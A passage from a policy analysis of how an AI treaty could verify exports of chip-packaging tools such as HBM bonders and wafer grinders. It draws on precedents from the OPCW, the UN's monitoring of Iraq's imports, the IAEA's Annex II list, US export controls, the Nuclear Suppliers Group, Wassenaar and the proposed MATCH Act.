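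The record for Schedule 1 chemicals is far better. States notify the OPCW of each transfer separately and also include it in their annual declarations. Members declared 29 transfers for 2023. Both the sender and the receiver reported 28 of them, and only the receiver reported the other. This test is less demanding than the one for Schedules 2 and 3, because it checks whether both states reported a transfer but not whether their quantities agreed. There were also very few transfers, and governments watch these chemicals closely. Still, the record suggests that two-sided reporting can work when the items are few and officials deal with each transfer individually.

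Bonders resemble Schedule 1 chemicals in that respect. Declaring a bonder doesn't require converting litres to kilograms or calculating a concentration, and each machine can have a serial number. Shipments that cross the end of a reporting period, pass through a third country or carry the wrong description would still cause mismatches. But even if 300 bonders were exported in a year and 70% produced a mismatch, the verification body would have 210 to resolve, fewer than half as many as the OPCW has.

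### The UN's monitoring of Iraq's imports

The closest precedent for declaring exports of dual-use equipment is the UN Security Council's scheme for Iraq. After the 1991 war, the Council banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. Sanctions cut off most of Iraq's trade, but the Council expected to relax them eventually, and Iraq would then be able to buy machines with both civilian and military uses. The chairman of the Council's sanctions committee sent the Council detailed rules for monitoring this trade (Eitel, 1995, *Letter Dated 7 December 1995 from the Chairman*), and the Council approved them in Resolution 1051 in 1996.

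The rules describe the scheme as a way to provide timely information, and expressly not as international licensing. Governments could still impose their own export controls. Ordinary dual-use goods only had to be declared, but a few especially sensitive items needed the inspectors' prior consent.

Suppose an Iraqi vaccine factory wanted to import a fermenter that was on the UN's list. The process would run as follows:

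1. Iraq notifies the UN's monitoring centre in Baghdad, which passes the form to a joint unit of UN and IAEA staff in New York.
2. The unit gives the transaction a unique number, and Iraq passes the number on to the seller.
3. Before the fermenter leaves, the seller's government sends the unit its own form. This names the supplier and the user, describes the machine and gives the expected date of shipment.
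4. Inspectors can tag the fermenter when it enters Iraq and later visit the factory to see whether it is there.

The shared number dealt with one of the problems in the chemical declarations, because the unit could match both forms to one sale even if Iraq and the supplier described the machine differently. Both forms were also due before shipment, whereas the IAEA may wait five months for an Annex II report.

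Several other rules went further than the Additional Protocol. Iraq had to report items that fell under general descriptions, while supplier governments had to report only those that the lists specified. If a transit country learned that goods had been redirected to Iraq, it had to notify the unit. Inspectors could compare the quantities Iraq was buying with its civilian needs. If the purchases looked excessive, the unit would first tell Iraq to stop making new arrangements to buy the item, and then recommend that all states stop agreeing to supply it.

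An unreported import counted as a violation in itself. Under the rules, inspectors who found an item in Iraq that should have been reported but was not had to presume strongly that Iraq had bought it for a banned purpose. They did not need to prove what the item was for, which is often the hardest thing to establish about dual-use equipment.

### How the Iraqi scheme performed

The scheme worked reasonably well while inspectors were in the country. *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, a history by UNMOVIC, the UN commission that took over the inspections in 1999, reports that there was no evidence between 1996 and 1998 that Iraq had tried to use its declared imports in banned programmes. Inspectors could compare the notifications with Iraq's twice-yearly declarations and then inspect the equipment. UNMOVIC (2006) later said the system gave "a high degree of confidence" that Iraq was not diverting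 dual-use goods.

But inspectors also found listed goods that Iraqi facilities had obtained outside the scheme. Iraq said they came from the "local market", meaning private Iraqi trading companies that imported foreign goods. UNMOVIC's account attributes these discoveries to inspectors rather than to a mismatch between two forms. If neither the foreign seller's government nor Iraq had reported a sale, there were no forms to compare.

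The inspectors left in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. Supplier governments kept sending notifications throughout. Iraq prepared its own but did not send them. Meanwhile, Iraq rebuilt a buying network of state companies, private traders and foreign middlemen. Through it, Iraq imported at least 380 engines from the Soviet-designed SA-2 missile for its own missile programme. Iraq used some of its purchases from this period to build the Al Samoud 2, a missile that UNMOVIC later ruled illegal.

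UNMOVIC pieced this together from inspections, interviews, Iraqi declarations and data recovered from computers. It concluded that the scheme became less effective once inspections stopped. However, Iraq's private trade was growing and money was flowing in at the same time, so evasion might have increased even with inspectors present. Still, suppliers' notifications were not enough to prevent a large illegal purchase. Iraq also bought some chemical and biological equipment outside the UN's procedures in those years, but UNMOVIC found no evidence that it was used for weapons, and Iraq later declared most of it.

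UNMOVIC did not publish the number of notifications or the share that matched, so the scheme can't be compared directly with the OPCW's figures. UNMOVIC was also assessing a system it had helped to run. The inspectors had powers that few governments would accept. A defeated Iraq had to let them go anywhere at any time, and UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* says this authority is unlikely to be a blueprint for future inspections. Even with those powers, the United Nations inspectors wrote in 1995 that no single part of their monitoring system, including the notifications, would be enough on its own.

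### When suppliers' information exposed a hidden programme

Iraq also provides the clearest cases in which information from suppliers exposed secret weapons work. Investigators sought out records of past sales, so routine notifications did not produce these successes.

The best-known case concerns Iraq's biological weapons. Inspectors found original packaging in Iraq from a foreign company's growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria. They traced the supplier, which told them which types and how much it had sold to Iraq. Growth media are ordinary medical supplies, so the purchases proved little, but the details gave inspectors something specific to confront Iraq with. In 1995 Iraq finally disclosed parts of its offensive biological weapons programme.

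Suppliers' records also helped inspectors identify dozens of pieces of chemical equipment that Iraq had bought for its weapons programme but not declared. To account for all the missiles that a former supplier had sold to Iraq, inspectors needed the quantity and serial numbers, which the supplier provided.

Governments shared their most sensitive records only once they were satisfied that the inspectors could keep them secret. Some supplier states never revealed the full extent of their help to Iraq's weapons programmes, according to UNMOVIC's *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005). A routine duty to declare exports might avoid part of this problem, because a government would hand over the record soon after the sale, before it became embarrassing.

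Iraq knew that inspectors had obtained information from some of its suppliers, but not exactly what the inspectors had learned. It often responded by volunteering new information, including the names of suppliers the inspectors had not known about. This supports having importers report before they see the exporter's declaration.

Iraq's biological programme also shows how a correct declaration can mislead. Iraq had failed to import large fermenters for a dedicated weapons plant, so it took most of the production equipment from civilian facilities that had bought it earlier for legitimate purposes. If supplier states had declared those sales and Iraq had confirmed them, the two reports would have matched. Inspectors would have discovered the diversion only by revisiting the civilian facilities and finding the machines gone, or by finding them elsewhere.

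## Choosing which packaging tools to list and keeping the list current

Bonders and thinning tools have ordinary civilian uses, as did the fermenters that Iraq moved into its weapons programme. Annex II of the Additional Protocol largely avoids such goods by listing equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear work. Most packaging tools would not meet an equivalent test for AI, so a treaty would need another way to keep its list short. It would also have to revise the list as the machines change, which the IAEA has not managed to do with Annex II.

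### How the nuclear test works

The phrase comes from Article III.2 of the NPT, which makes safeguards a condition of such exports but doesn't name the equipment. A group of exporting states, later called the Zangger Committee, therefore agreed on a list and published it in 1974, as Goodman and Stern recount. The Trigger List and Annex II follow the same principle.

It works because nuclear processes often require machines with unusual features. Mayhew gives the example of electrorefiners, which can separate uranium from used reactor fuel. Companies also use electrorefiners to refine gold and silver, but one for used fuel needs a radiation heat shield and a corrosion-resistant vessel. An expert could probably tell the two apart from the drawings.

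AI chips make no comparable demand on a bonder, since a memory stack and a laptop processor both need heat, pressure and accurate placement. Some toolmakers build bonders specifically for HBM, and the word "prepared" might also cover a general-purpose machine that the maker fits out for HBM before delivery. But these machines may differ from the ordinary version by little more than a replaceable bonding head and some settings, so a state that planned to cheat could order the ordinary version and refit it.

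Richard Hooper, an IAEA official, drew a more useful distinction during the negotiation of the Additional Protocol. He separated indicators that are necessary and sufficient for a process that produces nuclear material from those that only suggest one. Beryllium was only suggestive, because a state could achieve the same effects without it. By this standard, wafer thinning is necessary for tall memory stacks but far from sufficient to prove that a factory makes them. A thermocompression bonder is better evidence, but a factory with hybrid bonders could make the stacks without one.

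The nuclear negotiators were wary of anything ambiguous. The IAEA's secretariat had wanted Annex I to cover the production of beryllium, boron-10, lithium-6 and tritium, but the negotiators dropped all four. A list of packaging tools would start with the kind of dual-use item the nuclear list still leaves out.

### Telling AI-related machines from the rest

Performance might separate the machines if design doesn't. US rules set a fairly clear threshold for the memory itself, restricting HBM that transfers more than 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of the stack or package. According to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, this allows limited sales of HBM2 to China but stops every later generation. A bonder is harder to classify this way because the same machine may be able to stack several generations.

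For thermocompression bonders, placement accuracy is the most promising measure. ASMPT is aiming for an error of under 0.8 micrometres for HBM4, so a threshold of 1 micrometre would pick out the newest HBM machines. It would probably miss machines that can stack HBM3, the memory in Nvidia's H100, and a state with enough H100-class chips could still train powerful AI systems. Over time, the threshold would also catch a growing number of ordinary bonders, since other chipmakers are packing their connections closer together.

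Bond force is less helpful. A bonder tends to need more force as the number of joints grows, so a large server processor may need more than a memory chip. A minimum force could therefore cover the machines that bond processors but miss those that bond HBM. Wafer size doesn't help much either, because advanced factories use 300-millimetre wafers for most kinds of chips.

Chip thickness can help distinguish bonders for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from bonders for processors. A bonder for the tallest HBM4 stacks has to pick up chips less than 50 micrometres thick without cracking or bending them, and processors are usually thicker. But the part that picks up the chip is replaceable, and a buyer could order it separately. Thickness is therefore more useful combined with accuracy than as the only test.

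Hybrid bonders are easier to recognise because they join copper directly to copper, which is unusual. However, manufacturers also use hybrid bonding for phone cameras, flash memory and some desktop processors. Camera and flash factories mostly join whole wafers, whereas the machines that toolmakers are developing for HBM generally place one chip at a time. A list limited to machines that place individual chips would exclude much of the camera and flash industry. It would also leave a gap, because a factory could in principle bond whole memory wafers and cut them up afterwards.

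Hybrid bonders may matter for more than memory. Hsiao (2026), in *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding*, reports that China's largest chip equipment makers are buying their way into the technology. Analysts told the same outlet that stacking chips more densely is one of the few ways left for Chinese firms to narrow the performance gap, since US export controls limit their access to tools for making smaller transistors. An entry that covered only machines for HBM would miss hybrid bonders used for this purpose.

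Thinning tools are the hardest case. Manufacturers grind wafers for flash memory, camera sensors, smart cards and the power chips in electric cars, often to less than 100 micrometres. A requirement that the machine accept 300-millimetre wafers would exclude some tools for power chips and sensors, but not those for flash memory. A thickness limit would exclude few modern grinders, because a machine that can leave 50 micrometres of silicon can also leave 200.

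A thickness limit would at least be hard to evade. In theory, a state could avoid very thin wafers by stacking fewer chips. With four memory chips and a base chip in the same 775 micrometres, each layer could be about 155 micrometres thick. But a state that diverted finished HBM wafers would have to grind them until the copper vias were exposed, and the original factory would already have set the depth of those vias. The state could use thicker layers only if it made the wafers itself, with deeper vias.

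### What US export law covers

US export law has described chip assembly machines for decades, so it offers ready-made wording. The 2001 edition of the Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* covers computer-controlled die bonders, which fix bare chips in place, if they are specially designed for "hybrid integrated circuits", have a stage that travels more than 37.5 millimetres in each direction, and place chips more accurately than ±10 micrometres. Entry 3B991.b.3 of the current list has the same conditions, and is available in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations.

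This wording fits HBM bonders badly. A "hybrid" integrated circuit here is a module that combines bare chips with other components, and the term is unrelated to hybrid bonding. "Multichip" circuits are a separate type in the 2001 list, so an exporter could argue that a machine for stacking memory is outside the definition. The next paragraph of the entry covers machines that make multiple bonds in one operation. A thermocompression bonder, which forms thousands of joints in one press, seems to fit, although the paragraph's examples are older machines such as tape bonders.

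The wording on thinning is also loose. Entry 3B991.b.1.k covers equipment specially designed for "backside processing of wafers thinner than 100 micrometer and the subsequent separation thereof". A grinder that doesn't separate the wafer into chips might not be covered. A note excludes machines that lap or polish one side of a wafer to finish its surface.

Even if these entries apply, they have little effect, because they require a licence only on anti-terrorism grounds, which concern a few countries such as North Korea. The rules are much stricter for some etching machines that packaging plants use.

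| Tool | US entry | Destinations that need a licence because of the tool's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Die bonders more accurate than ±10 micrometres | 3B991.b.3.a | A few countries, on anti-terrorism grounds |
| Machines that make multiple bonds at once | 3B991.b.3.b | The same few countries |
| Equipment for the backs of wafers thinner than 100 micrometres | 3B991.b.1.k | The same few countries |
| Advanced etchers that cut the holes for through-silicon vias | 3B001.c.4 | Macau and 24 countries, including China |
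| Advanced etchers that expose the vias from the back of the wafer | 3B001.c.3 | Macau and the same 24 countries |

The strict entries reflect a December 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024), which restricted HBM and added to the list of restricted chipmaking equipment. CSIS says the additions cover equipment for HBM and advanced packaging, and singles out the tools for through-silicon vias. But the stricter equipment entries on the current list include no bonders or grinders. The United States therefore restricts the etchers that can finish thinning an HBM wafer but barely restricts the grinders that remove most of the silicon.

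A bonder may still need a licence because of who is buying it. CSIS notes that the rules on advanced chip production in China often cover any item under US export jurisdiction. Such rules depend on what the exporter knows about the customer, so they contain no wording that could be used in a list of machines.

Later changes have focused on other parts of the industry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule published in November, deals with chip exports, foreign data centres and the presumptions that apply to chip packagers. Its summary does not mention packaging tools. According to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), Congress is also considering the MATCH Act, which would extend US controls to chipmaking equipment from allied countries that do not adopt comparable restrictions. The effect on bonders would depend on which equipment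 the final law covers.

### What a list might look like

No government appears to have proposed a list of packaging tools for an AI treaty. The entries below are illustrative and borrow from the US wording. Engineers would need to test the thresholds against real sales.

| Entry | Possible threshold | What it would catch | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermocompression bonders, narrow | Placement error of 1 micrometre or less | The newest HBM machines | Misses machines that can stack older HBM |
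| Thermocompression bonders, broad | Placement error of 5 micrometres or less | Probably almost all HBM machines | Adds many bonders for ordinary processors |
| Hybrid bonders, narrow | Places individual chips | Most machines for stacking HBM or processors | Misses machines that bond whole wafers |
| Hybrid bonders, broad | Any direct copper bonding | Machines for chips and for whole wafers | Adds machines for cameras and flash memory |
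| Thinning tools, narrow | Etchers that detect when the vias appear | Factories that expose the vias by etching | Misses factories that only grind and polish |
| Thinning tools, broad | Can thin 300-millimetre wafers to below 100 micrometres | Probably almost all HBM factories | Adds machines for many ordinary chips |

Suppose toolmakers export 1,000 thermocompression bonders a year, of which 300 go to HBM plants. A narrow list entry might cover 200 machines, 180 of them for HBM. Then 90% of reports would concern HBM, but the list would miss 120 HBM machines. A broad entry covering all 1,000 would miss none, but only 30% of reports would concern HBM.

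The broad entry seems better for bonders. A cheat can read the list and buy a machine just outside the threshold, so the 120 missing machines are the ones it would choose. Because a declaration doesn't hold up the sale, an unnecessary report requires only some paperwork and disclosure from the exporter. The verification body could sort 1,000 reports by model and destination.

For thinning tools, the narrow entry is a better start. Reports on every capable grinder would mostly concern flash memory, sensors and power chips, and officials would have to clear up the clerical errors in all of them. Etchers that expose through-silicon vias are much closer to the nuclear idea of special-purpose equipment, although manufacturers also use these vias in products other than HBM. To deal with factories that only grind and polish, supplier states could keep records of grinder sales and hand them over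 when the verification body asks about a particular site.

The list would also have to specify how sellers measure accuracy. Suppose a bonder's errors along one axis follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 micrometres. About 68% of chips would land within 0.4 micrometres of the target, and 99.7% within 1.2. A seller could describe the machine as accurate to 0.4 or to 1.2 micrometres, which would place it on either side of a 1-micrometre threshold. The eCFR specifies the stricter convention, three standard deviations, for the alignment of some lithography machines but gives none for die bonders.

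Exporters could also get round a threshold through upgrades. A company could deliver a bonder rated at 6 micrometres and later send a better camera or unlock a more accurate mode. US law already controls some similar upgrades. One entry covers parts that raise the performance of certain lithography machines past the controlled level, and the December 2024 rule clarified that controls extend to software keys that unlock controlled equipment. A treaty could likewise require states to report parts and keys that bring a bonder within the list.

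The treaty could exempt laboratory machines. One US entry for chipmaking equipment covers only tools designed for volume production, such as those that accept standard wafer carriers. A similar exemption would spare universities some reporting, but the throughput limit for exempt machines would have to be low, since a state might accept slow machines to avoid detection.

### Why Annex II went out of date

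In 1996 most negotiators of the Additional Protocol agreed that the lists in its annexes would need updating, according to Goodman and Stern, but they disagreed about who should approve the changes. Some proposals would have required approval from the General Conference, which includes all IAEA members, or from every state with a protocol. Other negotiators feared that this would be too cumbersome.

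The negotiators settled on a compromise from Belgium, which became Article 16.b. The Board can amend the lists in either annex on the advice of a working group of experts, and any IAEA member can send someone to the group. An amendment takes effect four months after the Board adopts it, without approval from individual states. The chairman of the negotiations said the lists would need more frequent review than the rest of the protocol.

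Annex II still corresponds to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's Trigger List of April 1994. By 2023, the Group had amended the Trigger List 13 times since states adopted it for voluntary reporting, but no one had formally proposed an amendment to Annex II, and none appears to have followed since.

The Board has acted faster in the past. In October 1994, the secretariat proposed bringing the voluntary scheme's list into line with a change to the Trigger List, and the Board approved this in December. In February 1996, the secretariat proposed a new specification for nuclear-grade graphite, and the Board approved it in March. These were small changes drafted by the IAEA's own staff, and they created no binding duties. The secretariat has proposed no further changes to the voluntary scheme's list since the Board approved the Additional Protocol.

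Amending Annex II is harder. The working group would probably decide by consensus, so a few governments could hold up a change. The closest attempt was by a committee that met six times between 2005 and 2007. It considered a proposal to look at updating the annexes, among many other ideas, but could not agree on a recommendation on any topic. Mayhew says observers largely saw the committee's work as political rather than technical.

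Delay has also made the job bigger, because a government that proposed an update now would have to deal with decades of changes at once. Goodman and Stern say the simplified procedure has come to look like a significant hurdle. The benefits are uncertain too. Two papers at a 2022 IAEA symposium suggested that the secretariat tell governments what effect an update would have, which implies that many didn't know.

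Mayhew identifies several gaps in the old text. The reprocessing section concentrates on Purex, the most common chemical process, and doesn't cover electrorefiners. The coolant pump entry cites an American engineering standard that has changed since 1997 and doesn't expressly mention the circulators that do the same job in gas-cooled reactors. The list also exempts reactors designed to produce no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year. The exemption was apparently meant for small research reactors, but Mayhew points out that the thorium fuel cycle produces no plutonium, so reactors that use it may also be exempt.

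A packaging list could have similar flaws. An entry for machines that join solder bumps by heat and pressure would miss hybrid bonders, much as the reprocessing section misses electrorefiners. A better entry would describe the result, such as joining chips that contain through-silicon vias, whatever method the machine uses. It would still need a technical threshold, or almost any adaptable bonder might qualify.

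Numerical thresholds, by contrast, tend to become too broad over time. The US limit for die bonders has stayed at ±10 micrometres since at least 2001, while ASMPT is aiming for less than a tenth of that. The old limit still covers the new machines but no longer distinguishes them from ordinary ones. This is the safer problem for a declaration scheme, since it produces too many reports instead of too few.

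The United States could have changed the bonder entry, since it updated other parts of its list over the same period. It lowered a threshold for lithography machines from features of 500 nanometres to 45, although part of that drop comes from a new formula. Under the old formula, the current limit would be about 126 nanometres. The government has also issued several rules on chips and chipmaking equipment since October 2022. It seems to have left the bonder entry alone because bonders were a low priority. A treaty would therefore need someone responsible for checking the list, as well as a simple amendment procedure, to keep it current.

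### Keeping a packaging list current

Packaging technology changes faster than most nuclear technology. CSIS dates the commercial introduction of HBM to 2015 and HBM2 to 2016, and the HBM4 standard came out in April 2025. If negotiators had written a list in 2015 and left it unchanged for as long as the IAEA has left Annex II, it would have stayed the same until 2044. The slow move to hybrid bonding gives list-makers some warning, but it may be only a few years, since LG plans mass production by 2028.

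The fastest way to keep the list current would be to let a technical group revise it, with each revision automatically binding on all parties. The IAEA secretariat proposed something close to this in 1993, when its plan for voluntary reporting had states using the Trigger List "as amended from time to time". The Board insisted on approving each amendment for the purposes of the scheme. If governments wanted that safeguard for voluntary reports, they would probably want it for compulsory ones.

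Engineers from the supplier states know the machines best, but their governments may want to spare their own companies from reporting. Importing states might object to a list they had no part in writing. Companies would need time to learn about new entries, and some governments might have to change their regulations before they could require companies to report on them.

As a compromise, each revision could take effect after four months unless a set share of the parties, perhaps a third, objected. No single government could then block a change by withholding consensus. But outvoting a major supplier might achieve little. South Korean companies dominate sales of HBM bonders, so if South Korea refused to apply a new entry for these machines, most of the reports on them would be missing.

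The treaty could also require the verification body's staff to propose revisions every two years, or to explain publicly why none are needed. This would roughly match the pace of new HBM generations and keep each set of changes small, like those the IAEA's Board approved in 1994 and 1996. It would keep everyone from waiting for someone else to make a proposal, though it wouldn't guarantee agreement.

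Governments could begin reporting a new tool before they agree to make the reports compulsory. Goodman and Stern suggest reviving the IAEA's voluntary scheme with an updated list as a step towards amending Annex II. Similarly, the Netherlands and Singapore could volunteer reports on hybrid bonders while other parties debate the wording. However, a supplier whose customers wanted secrecy might not volunteer.

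Even after a quick revision, months could pass before suppliers' sales of a newly listed machine were declared. If the parties adopted a new entry on 1 January with the IAEA's four-month delay, it would take effect on 1 May. On the IAEA's reporting timetable, the first declarations might not arrive until 29 August. A state could use those eight months to stockpile the machine. The treaty could reduce this risk by requiring suppliers, when a new entry takes effect, to report their sales of the machine over the previous few years.

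## Coordinating the states that supply the tools

Exporting states agreed on a list of nuclear equipment long before any of them had to report sales of it to the IAEA. They worked through two informal groups, the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which still decide what to list and what to require of buyers. No such group exists for packaging tools. Several governments coordinate controls on chipmaking equipment, but mainly to keep it out of China, and an effective AI treaty would need China as a member.

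### How nuclear suppliers coordinate

Between 1971 and 1974, 15 states met in Vienna under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger to settle which equipment the NPT's export rule covered. According to the Zangger Committee (2026), they also wanted common conditions of sale, "on a basis of fair commercial competition". Without common conditions, a state that insisted on safeguards might have lost sales to one that didn't.

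The Committee's decisions are not legally binding, but members put them into their own export laws, and most told the IAEA in identical letters that they would. A buyer outside the NPT has to promise not to use the goods for weapons, accept IAEA safeguards, and re-export the goods only on similar terms. The Committee now has 39 members, including China, Russia and the United States. Any NPT party that supplies or could supply the listed goods may join if it is willing to apply the conditions and every existing member agrees.

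The Nuclear Suppliers Group began in 1975, after India tested a nuclear device and showed that a state could misuse technology imported for peaceful purposes. It has 48 participating governments, including China, which joined in 2004. The group maintains two lists. The Trigger List covers items made for nuclear use, and selling one "triggers" a requirement for safeguards in the receiving country. The dual-use list covers goods that other industries also need. The group added it in 1992 because Iraq had bought uncontrolled dual-use goods and used them to build Trigger List items.

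Participants agree on the lists and guidelines by consensus, but each government decides on its own exports. The group has no formal secretariat or general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna distributes the documents and keeps the official record.

When a government refuses to license a dual-use export, it tells the other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Suppose Germany refuses a licence for a precision machine tool because officials suspect a weapons programme. If the buyer then approaches a Swiss manufacturer, Swiss officials should consult Germany before they approve the sale. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* explains that this keeps a buyer from taking the same request to several suppliers and getting different answers.

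The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) can't force a member to comply with its guidelines. In January 2001, Russia sent nuclear fuel to India although 32 of the 34 members had said the shipment would contradict Russia's commitments. In 2008, the NSG exempted India from the rule that buyers must accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. Under the exemption, members regularly tell the group which transfers to India they have approved. These notices resemble export declarations, but they go to other suppliers instead of inspectors.

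The Additional Protocol creates the duty to report exports to the IAEA. A state with a protocol must therefore report its Annex II exports even if it is outside the NSG, and an NSG participant without one has no such duty. The NSG has no formal link with the IAEA. The IAEA Board used the Trigger List for its Voluntary Reporting Scheme but gave the suppliers no say over who reports.

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) tell each other when they refuse to sell a dual-use machine, but the Additional Protocol doesn't require them to tell the IAEA when they sell one. Since bonders and thinning tools are dual-use goods, the NSG is a better model for licensing them than for declaring them.

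### The Wassenaar Arrangement and parallel controls

The closest existing group is the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996. Its 42 member states coordinate controls on conventional weapons and dual-use goods, including chipmaking equipment. They exchange information about refused licences and, twice a year, summaries of their exports of the most sensitive dual-use goods to non-members.

Most countries with a stake in packaging tools belong to all three groups, but Singapore belongs to none and China is not in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

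| Country | Role in packaging tools | Zangger Committee | NSG | Wassenaar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Thermocompression bonders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Thinning tools and some bonders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Netherlands | Hybrid bonders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | Thermocompression and hybrid bonders | No | No | No |
| United States | Film deposition and other process equipment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
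| China | Toolmakers buying into hybrid bonding | Yes | Yes | No |

Wassenaar also works by consensus, and Russia is a member. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments have had little chance of getting it to agree to major new controls on chip technology. Russia could block a list of packaging tools even though it is not an important supplier of them.

The United States and some of its partners have responded by adopting matching national controls. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) imposed worldwide licence requirements on certain semiconductor, quantum and 3D-printing items that "the relevant multilateral regime", which appears to be Wassenaar, had not adopted. The bureau said several partners had introduced similar controls and that the United States would still try to add the items to the multilateral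 list.

The rule rewards countries that adopt equivalent controls. If Japan places its own control on a type of etcher covered by the rule, the bureau can add Japan to a published table for that etcher, and American companies then no longer need a licence to ship it there. Without that control, they would have to apply for a licence but could expect approval. An application to ship the etcher to China would face a presumption of denial.

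No single government can block this arrangement, and a country can align on one item without accepting the rest. The items eligible in 2024 included some etchers but not the US entries for die bonders or for processing the backs of wafers. Governments could add bonders later in the same way.

Matching controls give governments similar rules but no shared record of sales, which seriously limits their use for verification. They also make trade between aligned countries easier, so an American etching tool could go to a Japanese memory plant without a licence, even though a treaty body would still want to know about the shipment.

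### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, now before the US Congress, is more forceful, because it sets allied suppliers a deadline for adopting comparable controls. The timetable in the text introduced in April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), would run as follows:

1. Negotiations begin as soon as the act becomes law.
2. Within 60 days, US officials list the equipment and foreign plants that the act covers.
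3. Within 90 days, they brief Congress on the negotiations and on incentives for allies to cooperate.
4. By day 150, they either certify that all allied suppliers have adopted the controls or name those that have not, and issue rules extending US controls to exports from the named countries.

If the president signed the act on 31 December 2026, allies would have until 30 May 2027 to comply. Officials could extend the deadline once, to 28 August, for an ally taking concrete steps to do so. Officials could lift the US controls on an ally's exports after it complied, but would have to restore them if it later weakened its own rules. The act would expire after five years.

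An "allied supplier country" under this text is any country that makes covered equipment and is not a "country of concern", a category that includes China, Russia and North Korea. Singapore could therefore qualify without being a formal US ally.

The bill's minimum list names the tools that etch through-silicon vias or deposit material in them, but not bonders or grinders. But the list also covers all chipmaking equipment that already needs a US licence for "any destination in a country of concern", and the existing US entry for die bonders requires a licence for North Korea. Read literally, the bill could therefore extend the policy of denial to bonders bound for China, if that entry covers HBM bonders at all. Congress may not have intended this, and the wording may have changed since April.

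The bill could also affect bonders by seeking a policy of denial for almost any item sent to certain plants, including any that Huawei controls. This policy would cover foreign machines containing chips presumably made with US technology. It would probably apply to a South Korean bonder sent to a Huawei plant, even if the equipment list omitted bonders.

Congress had not passed the act by early December 2026. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which could pass that month, according to Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026). Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026) reports that a vote is likely in mid-December and that rejection is very unlikely while the act is linked to the defence bill. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of bills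 on chip sales to China that committee members want in the defence package, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for advanced lithography machines, and the Dutch government is trying to get the act removed from the defence bill. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign trade minister told parliament the Netherlands would not let others dictate its policies, and that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", but offered closer coordination with Washington.

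This dispute suggests that supplier states would resist a tool list that Washington wrote for them, even if they agreed with most of the entries. It doesn't show that the Netherlands would oppose export declarations, because the dispute is about refusing sales, which costs a toolmaker far more than reporting them.

### Whether one group could both deny and verify

Supplier states currently coordinate to stop China from getting advanced tools. A treaty that included China would use records of China's tools to check whether it was keeping its promises. Both tasks require governments to identify the important machines and find out who is buying them, so it may seem natural to give both tasks to the same group.

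There is a good practical case for doing so. Engineers who can write a control list can also write a declaration list, and licensing officials already ask exporters about the buyer and the destination. The nuclear groups also show that rivals can work together on such lists. China, Russia and the United States are all members of the Zangger Committee, which amended its list in November 2025. The change was modest, mainly clarifying when controls apply to heavy water and deuterium and updating the text on heavy water plants.

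Nuclear export controls and inspections also reinforce each other. NSG participants may supply Trigger List items to a state without nuclear weapons only if it accepts safeguards on all its nuclear activities, which gives a state that wants the equipment a reason to admit inspectors. A packaging group could offer China a similar bargain, in which suppliers would sell it bonders if it declared its packaging plants and opened them to the verification body.

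The MATCH Act, as introduced, contains no such offer. China could not end the policy of denial by declaring its factories or accepting inspectors, although an ally could end the US controls on its exports by adopting controls of its own. In July 2026, Beijing denounced the plan to put three export control measures aimed at China into the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Commentators cited in *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026) urged other countries to preserve their autonomy in technology trade. Their comments appeared in a state-run newspaper, so they are better evidence of China's public position than of what it would accept in negotiations.

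As long as a group enforces such a policy, China would have a strong reason not to share information with it. The MATCH Act would have US officials list covered Chinese plants every year and stop companies from servicing equipment there. A Chinese declaration that gave the serial number and address of every imported bonder would help those officials decide which machines to cut off. China might leave some bonders out just to keep them running. The verification body would then find a mismatch that looked like secret chip production.

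Combining the tasks would also make refused licences less informative. In the nuclear system, officials often refuse a licence because they have doubts about the particular buyer. If suppliers refuse every Chinese order for a certain bonder, a refusal is no evidence that the buyer planned to break a treaty. Suppliers would also have few sales to China to declare, and China would have more reason to build its own machines.

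Developing countries' objections to the nuclear supplier groups suggest that the problem would extend beyond China. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has long complained that suppliers unduly restrict exports of peaceful nuclear technology, and it wants all states to help negotiate export rules. At the NPT review conference in 2000, a working group could not agree on a text that mentioned the Zangger Committee, and the final document referred to the Committee's work only indirectly. It recommended periodically reviewing the list of items that trigger safeguards and asked that supplier arrangements be transparent. Opposition was not constant, since in 1990 and 1995 delegates had agreed on wording that named the Committee.

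The Nuclear Suppliers Group denies that its guidelines are discriminatory. It says most participants are themselves major importers and must give the same assurances as everyone else, and that almost all refusals have concerned countries with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. But a low number of refusals doesn't show how many buyers never applied because they expected to be refused.

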